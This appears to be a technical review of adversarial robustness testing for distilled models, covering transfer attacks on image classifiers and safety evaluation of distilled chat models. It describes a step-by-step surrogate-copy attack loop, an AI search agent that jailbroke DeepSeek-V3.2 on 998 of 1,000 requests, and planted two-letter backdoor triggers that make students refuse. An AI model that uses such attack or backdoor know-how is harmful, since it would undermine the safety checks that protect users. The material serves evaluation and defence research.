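The formula predicts the change in loss, which can be very different from the change in accuracy. In the linear picture, a transfer attack at 8/255 with 70% agreement raises the loss as much as a direct attack at 3.2/255. That is enough to fool the student on an image that a direct attack could flip at 2/255, but not on one that needs 5/255. An undefended network has many images that flip at small perturbations, so a transfer attack with 40% of the direct effect on the loss may cause almost as many errors as the direct attack. The same attack will cause far fewer errors on a robust network, where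 more images need a large perturbation.

Curvature can also make the estimate less accurate. PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, so its later steps depend on the surrogate's loss at points some distance from the original image. Two networks' gradients may be similar at the image itself but differ considerably farther away. Adversarially trained networks are nearly linear within a budget of 8/255, so the estimate should be better for them than for ordinary networks.

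The formula also fails when the student masks its gradients. If every $g_i$ is zero, the formula predicts no effect from either attack, but examples made on the teacher may still work well, so a transfer attack can expose masking.

### Robust students under a robust surrogate

Li and colleagues ran a transfer test alongside the direct attacks in their October 2026 comparison. They made adversarial examples on three robust surrogates and used them to test ResNet-18 networks trained in different ways. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 under transferred PGD examples.

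| How the ResNet-18 trained | WideResNet surrogate | VGG-19 surrogate | MobileNetV2 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, no teacher | 65.21% | 63.84% | 63.25% |
| TRADES, no teacher | 65.64% | 63.89% | 63.00% |
| Squeeze training, no teacher | 66.92% | 66.41% | 66.10% |
| ARD | 66.25% | 65.57% | 64.85% |
| RSLAD | 66.70% | 66.28% | 65.82% |
| AdaAD | 66.80% | 66.59% | 66.15% |
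| CGARD | 66.94% | 66.60% | 66.19% |

On adversarial examples made on the WideResNet, all the networks score between 65.21% and 66.94%, a range of 1.7 points, compared with 5.6 points under direct PGD. The lowest-scoring network had no teacher, and the six distilled students differ by at most 0.7 points. With 10,000 test images, each score has a standard error of almost 0.5 points.

The transfer test also does not show the teacher's contribution. In the first column, squeeze training without a teacher correctly classifies only two fewer images out of 10,000 than CGARD, although CGARD was clearly more robust against AutoAttack.

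Li and colleagues don't say whether the WideResNet surrogate is the teacher, so these may not be attacks on the teacher. In *CARD*, their companion paper, they trained the surrogates separately, and the same may well be true here. It is safest to read the first column as a test using a network with the teacher's architecture.

### When the surrogate is certainly the teacher

Zhao, Wang and Wei (2023) state in *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* that they used the robust teacher as the surrogate. In their method, B-MTARD, an ordinary teacher supplies the student's targets for clean images and a robust teacher supplies those for altered images. During training, the method adjusts each teacher's temperature until their outputs have similar entropy, so that neither gives much sharper labels than the other. It also shifts weight towards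 whichever teacher the student is learning from more slowly.

The robust teacher for CIFAR-10 is a WideResNet trained with TRADES. Zhao and colleagues used the same version of PGD, with a budget of 8/255, for both tests, so the tests differ only in which network was attacked. The last column below is the accuracy lost to the transfer attack divided by the accuracy lost to the direct attack.

| How the ResNet-18 trained | Clean | Direct PGD | PGD on the teacher | Transfer loss divided by direct loss |
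|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.20% | 48.12% | 64.84% | 0.54 |
| TRADES | 83.00% | 53.83% | 63.61% | 0.66 |
| ARD | 84.11% | 52.96% | 63.50% | 0.66 |
| RSLAD | 83.99% | 55.73% | 63.96% | 0.71 |
| ABSLD | 83.21% | 56.10% | 62.91% | 0.75 |
| B-MTARD | 88.20% | 54.40% | 65.29% | 0.68 |

ABSLD, a distillation method designed to make robustness more even across classes, has the highest accuracy under direct PGD and the lowest under the transfer attack, which uses adversarial examples made on the teacher. Standard adversarial training has the lowest accuracy under direct PGD but beats most of the distilled students under the transfer attack. Across all nine defended networks that Zhao and colleagues tested, transfer accuracy has a correlation of about 0.85 with clean accuracy and about −0.4 with direct-attack accuracy. Nine networks are too few to establish that the second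 correlation is negative, but there is no sign of the positive correlation a tester would want.

The direct and transfer results are just as hard to reconcile for other students and datasets. With a MobileNetV2 student, an earlier version of B-MTARD had the second-highest accuracy of the nine networks under the transfer attack (66.30%) and the lowest under the direct attack (47.99%). On CIFAR-100, ABSLD beat standard adversarial training by 11 points under the direct attack (32.99% against 22.02%) but by only 0.3 points under the transfer attack.

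The one-step formula suggests a reason. A more robust student usually has smaller gradients, which makes $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ smaller. But if it became robust by copying its teacher, its gradient signs may also agree with the teacher's more often, which makes $1-2m$ larger. Suppose a direct attack raises one student's loss by 1.0 and another's by 0.6, and their gradient signs agree with the teacher's on 70% and 85% of the mass, respectively. The transfer attack then raises their losses by 0.40 and 0.42, so the transfer test gives nearly the same result for both students even though the second is much more robust.

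The ratios in the table are highest for the students that do best under direct attack, which fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it. Every network loses about 20 points under the transfer attack, so the ratio has to rise as the loss under direct attack falls, whatever the cause. Measuring the sign agreement would show whether the explanation is right and needs only one gradient per image from each network, but Zhao and colleagues didn't report it.

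B-MTARD's transfer score is high because its clean accuracy is high, at 88.20%. Attacks made on the teacher lower that accuracy by 22.9 points, the largest drop in the comparison. The three networks trained without a teacher lose between 19.4 and 20.1 points, and the distilled students lose between 20.0 and 22.9. This could mean that distilled students share some of their teacher's weaknesses, though the difference is small and the students that lose most also have the highest clean accuracy. In Li and colleagues' figures, the distilled students lose no more than the other networks.

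The teacher was still useful to an attacker who could make few queries to the student. Zhao and colleagues also ran the gradient-free Square Attack with 100 queries per image, and B-MTARD kept 79.82% accuracy. Adversarial examples made on the teacher reduced accuracy to 65.29% without any queries to the student. AutoAttack, with full access to the student, reduced it to 47.44%.

Zhao and colleagues never used the ordinary teacher as a surrogate, although the student learned from both teachers. Like Li and colleagues, they also left the undefended network out of the transfer tests.

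### Ordinary teachers and compressed copies

For ordinary teachers, the best evidence is the ImageNet experiment by Ojha and colleagues, in which about half of the examples that fooled a teacher also fooled its students. A strong direct attack leaves an undefended network with almost no accuracy, so testing an ordinary student only with attacks made on its teacher can overstate its worst-case accuracy by tens of points. For the robust students that Zhao and colleagues distilled on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD differed by 7 to 18 points between attacks made on the teacher and attacks made on the student.

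*Attacking Compressed Vision Transformers* (Parekh, Shukla and Shah, 2022) reports that attacks on ordinary ImageNet transformers transferred very well to distilled versions. The paper suggests that this happens because the distilled networks depend heavily on their teacher's probabilities. But that explanation treats the original transformer as the teacher, while elsewhere the paper says the distilled networks learn from a convolutional network. The attacks may therefore have transferred because the original and distilled transformers have similar architecture and training data. The distilled networks were also about the same size as the originals, so the experiment provides little evidence about small students.

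Pruned networks are a useful comparison because they keep their source's weights. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023) made adversarial examples on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and tested them on copies with 10% to 50% of the filters removed. PGD examples left ResNet50 with 7.8% accuracy and its pruned copies with 7.1% to 8.3%. They concluded that pruning doesn't undermine robustness.

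That conclusion goes too far, because they never attacked the pruned networks directly. Their PGD budget was also 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 77/255), which is large enough for the examples to fool almost any network. PGD examples made on ResNet50 reduced the accuracy of networks with three unrelated architectures to between 8.6% and 12.5%, which is close to guessing.

Their CW results are more informative because that attack looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The table shows the results for the CW examples made on ResNet50.

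| Network given the examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on the examples | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 itself | 78.1% | 68.3% | 9.8 points |
| ResNet50, 10% pruned | 80.6% | 71.4% | 9.2 points |
| ResNet50, 50% pruned | 70.4% | 60.4% | 10.0 points |
| MobileNet | 79.2% | 78.5% | 0.7 points |
| DenseNet121 | 83.3% | 83.0% | 0.3 points |
| VGG19 | 79.6% | 78.5% | 1.1 points |

The pruned copies lost as much accuracy as the source, even with half of their filters removed, while the unrelated networks lost almost none. With DenseNet121 as the source, the pruned copies lost 14 to 18 points, while the source lost only 11. Inherited weights therefore matter a great deal when the perturbation is small. A distilled student often has a different architecture from its teacher and starts from random weights, so in this respect it is closer to the unrelated networks in the lower half of the table.

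Matachana and colleagues found a similar contrast between two ways of pruning a CIFAR-10 network. Universal perturbations made on networks pruned after training harmed the full network as much as perturbations made on the full network itself. Those made on networks pruned during training, whose remaining weights developed differently, were only about half as harmful. They suggest that a company could defend its model by shipping differently compressed versions, so that one perturbation doesn't break every device. This would make it harder to attack all the devices, but it wouldn't make any single version more robust.

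### Examples passed between vision-language models

The most recent result is for CLIP, a public family of models that classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions. In *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026) used four CLIP models with different image encoders and no adversarial training. They attacked each model with 10 steps of PGD and tested the resulting examples on the other three. The ViT-B/32 model lost no more than 20% of its performance on several of the eight datasets. Models with transformer encoders were more robust to the transferred examples than those with ResNet encoders.

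Fu and colleagues call this proxy adversarial robustness, but the term overstates the result. High accuracy on another model's adversarial examples shows that the attack transferred poorly, and these models are still vulnerable to direct attacks. The perturbation budget was also only 1/255, an eighth of the usual one. Zhang and colleagues showed this year that larger perturbations made on public image models can fool even commercial systems.

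The effect is useful in training because a second CLIP model that still classifies the first one's adversarial examples correctly can act as the first one's teacher on those examples, which avoids adversarially training a large teacher. Used on its own, this method reduced the ViT-B/32 model's clean accuracy on a set of food photographs from 75% to 61%. Fu and colleagues avoid most of that loss by starting with a low learning rate and repeatedly averaging in weights from this early stage. However, none of the four CLIP models had learned from another before the transfer test, so the result can't show how well a CLIP teacher's adversarial examples would work on its own distilled student.

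### The teacher is not always the best surrogate

In Li and colleagues' table, every network does worst on the examples from MobileNetV2, the smallest surrogate, and best on those from the WideResNet, the surrogate most like the teacher. The difference is 0.75 points for CGARD and 2.6 for TRADES. A tester who uses only the teacher may therefore miss a more effective transfer attack, though one comparison can't establish that small surrogates are generally better for attacking small targets.

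An attacker can also combine surrogates. Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025), in *Teach Me to Trick*, attacked a GoogLeNet classifier on CIFAR-10 with adversarial examples made on a ResNet-50, a DenseNet and an ensemble that averages the two networks' outputs. They then distilled both networks into one ResNet-18 and made the examples on that instead. One version of the ResNet-18 switched teachers every four epochs, and the other matched both at once. The GoogLeNet was neither a teacher nor a student in this distillation.

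| Network under attack | One-step success on GoogLeNet | PGD success on GoogLeNet | Time for 10,000 PGD examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet itself (direct attack) | 88% | 100% | 176 seconds |
| ResNet-50 | 78% | 93% | 70 seconds |
| DenseNet | 76% | 91% | 140 seconds |
| Ensemble of the two | 77% | 96% | 201 seconds |
| ResNet-18, alternating teachers | 86% | 95% | 33 seconds |
| ResNet-18, both teachers at once | 83% | 93% | 32 seconds |

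With one gradient step, attacks made on the distilled surrogate with alternating teachers worked nearly as well as a direct attack and 9 points better than attacks made on the ensemble. With PGD, the ensemble was slightly ahead. Pradhan and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the decision boundaries. Close to the image, the distilled network's boundary almost coincides with GoogLeNet's, so its first gradient gives a good direction for the attack. Further out, the boundaries separate, which makes the later steps of PGD less effective. This is the curvature problem described earlier, although they drew the boundaries for only one image, of a cat.

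There are several reasons to doubt that distillation made the surrogate better. The experiment has no ResNet-18 trained on the labels alone, so the advantage could come from the architecture. Pradhan and colleagues also tried 16 combinations of training settings, whose PGD success ranged from 83% to 95%, and chose the ones to report by how well they worked on the target, which an attacker without access to the target couldn't do. The typical change per pixel was about 25 on the scale from 0 to 255, three times the usual budget, which makes it hard for any surrogate to fail. The saving in time is more convincing, because one small network needs much less computation than two large ones.

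Raising the temperature from 1 to 5 lowered the attack's success in nearly every setting, by up to 10 points for PGD. This may be because very soft labels blur the boundaries the surrogate has to reproduce.

### A copy distilled from the student's own answers

An attacker who can query the student doesn't need the teacher, because the student's answers are enough to train a surrogate. *Model Mimic Attack* (Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly improves the surrogate until an adversarial example made on it fools the attacked model. In the paper, "teacher" means the attacked model and "student" means the attacker's copy. Here the attacked model would be the deployed student, so the steps below use "target" and "copy" instead.

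1. Query the target on a few images, including the one to be altered, and record its probabilities.
2. Train the copy until it matches the target on all of them.
3. Run PGD on the copy to produce a batch of adversarial examples.
4. Send each example to the target. If the target gives the same wrong label as the copy, the attack has succeeded.
5. Otherwise, add the examples and the target's answers to the training set and return to step 2.

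The copy learns something from each failed attack about how the target behaves near the image under attack. It only has to match the target there, so it can be small.

Lukyanov and colleagues prove that the loop succeeds after a finite number of rounds, given three assumptions. The copy must match the target almost exactly on every point in its training set. The difference between their outputs must change no more steeply than a limit $\beta$ anywhere within the permitted distance of the image, and $\beta$ must be the same in every round. Finally, PGD must find an adversarial example for the copy in every round.

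The proof rests on the fact that an endless sequence of points in a bounded region has to bunch up somewhere. Sooner or later, a new adversarial example $x'_N$ lands very close to an earlier one, $x'_k$, which is already in the training set. The copy matches the target at $x'_k$ to within $\varepsilon/4$, where $\varepsilon$ is now a tolerance on the probabilities and not the perturbation budget. Because the difference between the two networks can't change quickly, they must nearly match at $x'_N$ too:

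$$\|S_N(x'_N) - T(x'_N)\| \ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{4} + \beta\,\|x'_N - x'_k\| \ <\ \varepsilon$$

Here $S_N$ is the copy in round $N$ and $T$ is the target. Suppose the copy gives a wrong label a probability of 60% and the next most likely label 30%, and the tolerance is below 15 points. The target must then give the wrong label more than 45% and the other label less than 45%, so it makes the same mistake.

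The theorem doesn't show that every student can be broken. If the target is right everywhere within the permitted distance, no attack can succeed, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions has to fail. Most likely, a copy that has learned enough about the target stops having adversarial examples of its own. The theorem also sets no practical limit on the number of rounds, because a space with 3,072 dimensions can hold an enormous number of points before any two have to be close. Finally, it requires a target that returns probabilities. Lukyanov and colleagues say that the proof would need significant changes for a target that returns only a label.

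In their experiments, the loop attacked an ordinary ResNet50 with 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, using a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255). With a small convolutional network as the copy, it took 33 queries on average to find its first adversarial example, compared with 368 for Square Attack. Larger copies needed hundreds of starting images, so the attack took 530 queries with a ResNet18 and 4,160 with a ResNet34. The comparison with other attacks is loose, since the budgets were not all the same, some figures came from other papers, and the averages include only successful attacks.

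It is also unclear how much the loop itself contributes. After the first round, which used 10 queries for training data, 66% of the copy's adversarial examples fooled the target. After the tenth round, and 100 queries in total, 68% did. If repeated distillation were making the copy a much better surrogate, this percentage should have risen more. An undefended target may simply be easy to fool with perturbations of 13/255. A control with random noise of the same size would have tested this, and a robust target would have been a harder and more relevant test.

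No study described here tests attacks from all the main types of surrogate on the same distilled student, so the types can't yet be ranked by how well their attacks work. They also differ in what they require of the attacker.

| Surrogate | What the attacker needs | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The student's teacher | A public or leaked teacher | Zhao and colleagues: robust students keep 63% to 65% on CIFAR-10 |
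| Another network of the student's size | Similar training data | Li and colleagues: up to 2.6 points stronger than the WideResNet |
| An ensemble | Several networks for the same task | Pradhan and colleagues: 96% PGD success, against 91% and 93% for its members |
| A copy of the student | Queries that return probabilities | Lukyanov and colleagues: 33 queries on an undefended target |

Attacks made on a sibling student, distilled from the same teacher, are also worth testing on images. The sibling could share the student's small size and whatever the student learned from the teacher. In the text experiments by Guo and colleagues, however, examples made on siblings were slightly less effective than those made on the teacher.

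### What a fair transfer test must include

A transfer score needs more supporting information than a score from a direct attack, because a weak surrogate and a robust student both lower the attack's success rate.

- **Identify the surrogate completely.** That means the exact checkpoint and how it became robust, not just "a robust WideResNet".
- **Show that the attack worked on the surrogate.** The CW examples in Vora and colleagues' test left their own source network with 68% accuracy, so a high score on them means very little.
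- **Attack the student directly at the same budget.** The budget must also be small enough to separate one network from another, which 77/255 is not.
- **Use several surrogates.** The teacher, a network of the student's size and a copy trained on the student's answers would cover three different attackers.
- **Report clean accuracy and the loss from it.** B-MTARD had the highest transfer accuracy in its comparison and also lost the most points.
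- **Run the same examples on a control.** This should be a network of the student's size that trained without the teacher.

Sign agreement between the teacher's and student's gradients would be easy to measure as well. If the signs agree on barely half of the gradient mass, a high transfer score depends more on the teacher's quality as a surrogate than on the student's robustness.

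## Can the same tests judge a distilled chat model?

Testers can score a classifier by counting its right answers, but a chat model writes free text, and a request for dangerous instructions has no single right answer. Testers therefore replace accuracy with a harm rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Most papers call this the attack success rate, and lower is better.

Developers usually distill chat models differently too. They often can't get a commercial teacher's probabilities, so they collect its written answers and train the student to reproduce them. The student is often a finished chat model, and distillation can damage the safety training it already has. An image student that starts from random weights has no earlier training to damage.

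### Judging free text

A large test produces too many answers for people to read, so another language model judges them. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, collected nine verdicts from a judge model on each answer and used the majority. Voting reduces the randomness in the verdicts, but it can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,642 human labels of answers from four open models. A first judge had flagged all of these answers as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed with it in only 1,437 cases, or about 22%. On a balanced subset, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. These were difficult cases, because the set left out everything the first judge had passed, including most plain refusals, so judges are probably more accurate over a whole test.

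The errors also depend on how a model writes, which is a problem when comparing a student with its teacher. Let $h$ be the true harm rate, $s$ the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

$$h_{\text{measured}} = s\,h + f\,(1-h)$$

Suppose both models answer 5% of requests harmfully and the judge catches 90% of those answers. If the judge also wrongly flags 2% of the teacher's harmless answers and 8% of the student's, the measured rates are 6.4% for the teacher and 12.1% for the student. The student's measured rate is almost twice the teacher's, although their true rates are the same.

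*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. With a precision of 50%, a measured rate of 40% becomes 20%. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful answers the judge missed, so the corrected rate can be too low.

### Sampling more than one answer

A chat model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, sampled ten answers to each prompt and had a judge score each answer from 0 to 1. They report both the mean score and the maximum, which matters more when an attacker can repeat the prompt. If nine answers score 0 and one scores 0.9, the mean is 0.09 and the maximum is 0.9.

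Suppose one student has a 5% chance of answering any harmful prompt harmfully. With ten answers per prompt, the share of prompts that get at least one harmful answer is

$$1 - (1-0.05)^{10} \approx 40\%$$

Another student always fails on the same 5% of prompts and never on the rest, so its failure rate stays at 5% however many answers the tester samples per prompt. A test with one answer per prompt would give both students about the same score.

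Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, independently each time, a safe model has an 18% chance of at least one flag in ten answers and an 87% chance in a hundred answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that much of the apparent success of a popular attack, which may try a request up to 10,000 times, comes from such errors. Collecting several flagged answers for a request makes the verdict more reliable.

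### Limiting effort instead of the input

Attacks on chat models have no equivalent of the perturbation budget. Harmful instructions that a chat model gives are harmful whatever the prompt looked like, so an attacker can use a prompt of any length and style. The worst-case attack success rate over all possible prompts would probably be close to 100% for many chat models, so it would be useless for comparing them.

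A tester can limit the attacker's effort instead. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures effort by the computation an attack uses. It does not test attacks adapted to a particular defence, and it counts every success equally, however serious the harm. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that adversarial problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than they were for classifiers.

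Weak search is another problem. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reported that skilled people still outperformed automated attacks, because gradients are less useful when the input consists of separate words. Automated search has improved since then. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), Shen, Fu and colleagues used an AI agent that got harmful answers from DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open model, on 998 of 1,000 requests within 20 rounds. DeepSeek-V3.2 also scored the answers, so the true number may be lower.

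### Why a fixed benchmark is a third kind of test

Most safety tests of chat models give every model the same published list of harmful or adversarial prompts. Such a test is neither a direct attack on the student nor a transfer attack from the teacher, because nobody searched for prompts that work on either model. Some lists include prompts that researchers found by attacking other models, but those models usually have no connection with the student.

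| Test | Model on which the search runs | What the tester has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | None, or unrelated models | Run a published list of prompts |
| Direct attack | The student | Run a new search on each student, with a set limit on effort |
| Transfer attack | The teacher | Search on the teacher with the same limit, then give every final prompt to the student |

All three tests should use the same underlying requests, the same judge and the same number of sampled answers. If the judge labels the answers correctly, each test gives a lower bound on the worst-case harm rate. As with classifiers, if a direct attack does less damage than a transfer attack, it has missed weaknesses that the transfer attack found. It is worth testing the student on prompts from attacks on the teacher because Angell and colleagues found that distillation on harmless outputs alone can make two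 models share weaknesses.

Shen and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1, using a fixed benchmark and direct attacks. They then gave the student extra safety training and repeated the tests. All the requests in these tests came from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests.

| Test on HarmBench | Harm rate before safety training | Harm rate after |
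|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | 79.75% | 14.25% |
| Three standard automated searches | 29.75% to 42.50% | 1.25% each |
| The search agent | 72.75% | 18.00% |

Before the safety training, every search found a lower harm rate than the fixed benchmark did, although a search could have submitted the benchmark's own prompts. Either the searches worked poorly or the two tests scored answers differently. After the training, a tester who ran only the three standard searches would have put the harm rate at about 1%, when the agent could reach 18%. Even 18% may be too low for an unfamiliar attacker of similar strength, because the student's training prompts came from the same kind of agent.

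Those training prompts would have made a good transfer test because they had all succeeded against DeepSeek-V3.2, which was also the teacher for the safety training. Shen and colleagues used them to train the student but don't report how the student responded to them before that training.

### A teacher's refusals can make a student less safe

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (February 2026) tried to make three open chat models safer by distilling refusals into them from a teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini. They collected the teacher's answers to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained each student on those answers for two epochs.

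The test was a fixed benchmark of 3,150 other prompts in English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Only four of these languages appeared in the training data. GPT-4o judged each answer safe, unsafe or invalid. The teacher's harm rate was 3.1%.

| Student | Before | After distillation | Mean of repeated runs | After training on simple refusals only |
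|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 12.4% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 19.7% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 4.0% |

Gemma's harm rate roughly quadrupled and Qwen's rose by about half. Llama's barely changed, averaging slightly less than the original 12.5% over four runs. But its share of safe answers fell from 77.3% to an average of 73.4% because more of its answers were invalid, which the harm rate alone does not show. A model's harm rate can also rise because it gives fewer invalid answers. Before distillation, Qwen gave invalid answers to 87% of the Swahili prompts. Afterwards it wrote more coherent Swahili, and some of the new answers were harmful.

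The damage also occurred in a larger student and with a different training method. The harm rate of a Llama model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3.2% to 11.6%. For Gemma-2-2B, updating all the weights did almost as much damage as the method used for the main results, which updates only a small set of added weights.

Zhang and colleagues propose three causes that may reinforce each other:

- **Borderline training data.** Many of o1-mini's answers were not plain refusals. They discussed the sensitive subject at length while staying technically safe, which may blur the student's sense of what to refuse. A judge model put 33.1% of the answers in this group and 57.2% among simple refusals.
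- **Amplified weaknesses.** The student may copy the teacher's occasional failures and exaggerate them.
- **Catastrophic forgetting.** Training on a narrow task can erase what a network learned earlier. All three students also became worse at school mathematics, by 5 to 8 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues directly tested only the first cause. When they trained the students on simple refusals alone, Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been before any distillation, and Gemma's increase shrank from 16.6 points to 7.0. This is good evidence that the choice of answers matters. But the smaller dataset also left out the 9.7% of answers that the judge had called neither simple nor borderline, some of which could be harmful. The improvement could have come from removing those answers or from removing the borderline ones.

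The same experiment weakens the case for forgetting, which Zhang and colleagues call the most significant cause. The students trained on simple refusals lost about as much mathematical ability as before, yet two of them became safer, so whatever caused that loss was evidently not enough to make them less safe.

Detailed answers from a teacher can also make a student safer. Shen and colleagues trained their student on the teacher's explanations of why an adversarial prompt was dangerous, and its average harm rate over four benchmarks fell from 66.7% to 6.7%. Training on only the teacher's final refusals to the same prompts lowered it to 62.6%. That student started out very unsafe, whereas the three students in the refusal study already had fairly low harm rates, which left more room for them to rise.

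### Mixed results for reasoning students

Developers also distil reasoning by training a student on a stronger model's worked solutions to improve its mathematics and programming. The training data need not include any safety examples. In January 2026, Li and colleagues compared 32 open models, including several that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, on five fixed benchmarks. They also added the same attack text for every model.

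Under the milder type of attack, the distilled students based on Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B were safer than the models they came from, while three others showed negligible improvement or got worse. The worst result was for Llama-3.1-70B, whose harm rate on one benchmark rose from 7.9% to 58.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that simple distillation of reasoning systematically degrades safety, but these results are too mixed to support that.

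The scoring rule matters here too. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before its final answer, and Li and colleagues count a response as harmful if either the reasoning or the answer is harmful. These are the results for Qwen3-8B and the distilled student on SorryBench, one of the five benchmarks.

| Attack and scoring | Qwen3-8B | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|
| Milder attack, whole response | 16.1% | 9.0% |
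| Milder attack, final answer only | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Stronger attack, whole response | 36.5% | 37.3% |
| Stronger attack, final answer only | 17.8% | 22.5% |

The student is clearly safer under the milder attack. Under the stronger one, the two models are almost level if the scoring includes the thoughts, but the student is nearly 5 points worse if it includes only the final answer. A tester should choose the scoring rule based on whether users will see the thoughts.

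*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, June 2026) compared four students distilled from R1 with ordinary chat models of the same size and family, across a wider range of behaviour. The safety score (one minus the harm rate) fell from 80% to 20%, but privacy improved. When earlier examples in the prompt encouraged the model to reveal personal details, the chat models did so 96.5% of the time and the distilled students 49.7%.

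The averages can hide large differences between students. Kini and colleagues report that average toxicity rose slightly, from 17.7% to 20.3%, but the first figure includes a chat model with no distilled counterpart. Without it, the chat models average 20.0%, so the average barely changed. Toxicity fell from 32.6% to 15.7% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student but rose from 8.1% to 19.7% for the Llama student. Stereotyped answers to neutral prompts more than doubled on average, but nearly all of that increase came from the smallest student.

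It is also unclear how much distillation contributed to the fall in safety. According to Li and colleagues, DeepSeek built some of its students from base models, including Qwen2.5-14B, that had not been through instruction tuning, the stage that usually includes safety training. Kini and colleagues compare the Qwen2.5-14B student with the instruction-tuned version of that model, so the student may be less safe partly because it never went through that stage.

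### Backdoors and the student without a teacher

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger in the input switches on. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, November 2026) showed that a student can have the same backdoor as its teacher without having inherited it.

Researchers trained teachers from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to refuse ordinary requests that contained a rare two-letter string. The string always came at the end of the request for some teachers and at a random position for others. They then distilled each teacher into a smaller student using 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the string. They also trained a control student of the same size on the same prompts without the teacher, using the fixed refusal for the 150 prompts with the string and human-written answers for the rest.

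A student that refuses whenever it sees any odd string has not learned the same backdoor as one that responds only to the trigger. To separate the two, Sumit and colleagues also tested six other two-letter strings and calculated selectivity:

$$S = A - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j$$

Here $A$ is the refusal rate with the real trigger and $C_j$ is the rate with control string $j$. A value near 1 means the model responds to the trigger and almost nothing else, while a value near 0 means the trigger has no special effect. The table shows averages over three training runs.

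| Family and trigger position | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, at the end | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama, at the end | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, at the end | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Qwen, random | 0.45 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Llama, random | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Gemma, random | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.10 |

With the trigger at the end, Gemma's teacher and student have similar selectivity, but this doesn't show that the student inherited the backdoor, because the control student is almost as selective. The 150 triggered examples were enough to teach the backdoor. The same is true of Llama. If an attacker had been able to write both the prompts and the answers in the training data, replacing the teacher with a clean one would not have protected either student.

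The Qwen student did depend on its teacher. When it trained on the teacher's written answers without the probabilities, its selectivity was 0.40, so the text accounted for about three quarters of the teacher's contribution. This student and the control trained on the same refusals for the triggered prompts, so the difference must come from the other 2,850 answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that a small student fits a related model's writing more easily than human writing and has more capacity left for the few triggered examples.

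Reusing the teacher's test inputs on a student can also miss the student's backdoor. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end of the request still refused 44% to 89% of the time when it appeared inside the request. Their students refused 10% to 14% of the time when the trigger was inside the request, but 85% to 88% when it was at the end. A tester who tried only the inside position would have concluded that distillation had nearly removed the backdoor.

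When no training prompt contained the trigger, selectivity stayed within 0.004 of zero in every family. Filtering the prompts therefore worked against this simple trigger. However, other researchers have designed backdoors that survive distillation even when their triggers don't appear in the training prompts. The experiments covered only one trigger string, one harmless refusal and models with at most 4 billion parameters.

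The refusal study by Zhang and colleagues needs the same kind of control. It compared the trained student only with the student before training, so it can't separate the effect of o1-mini's answers from the effect of any further training on harmful prompts. Training the student on the same prompts with a standard refusal that no teacher wrote would separate the two effects. If Gemma's harm rate also rose to about 20% after that training, o1-mini's answers would not be the cause of the rise.
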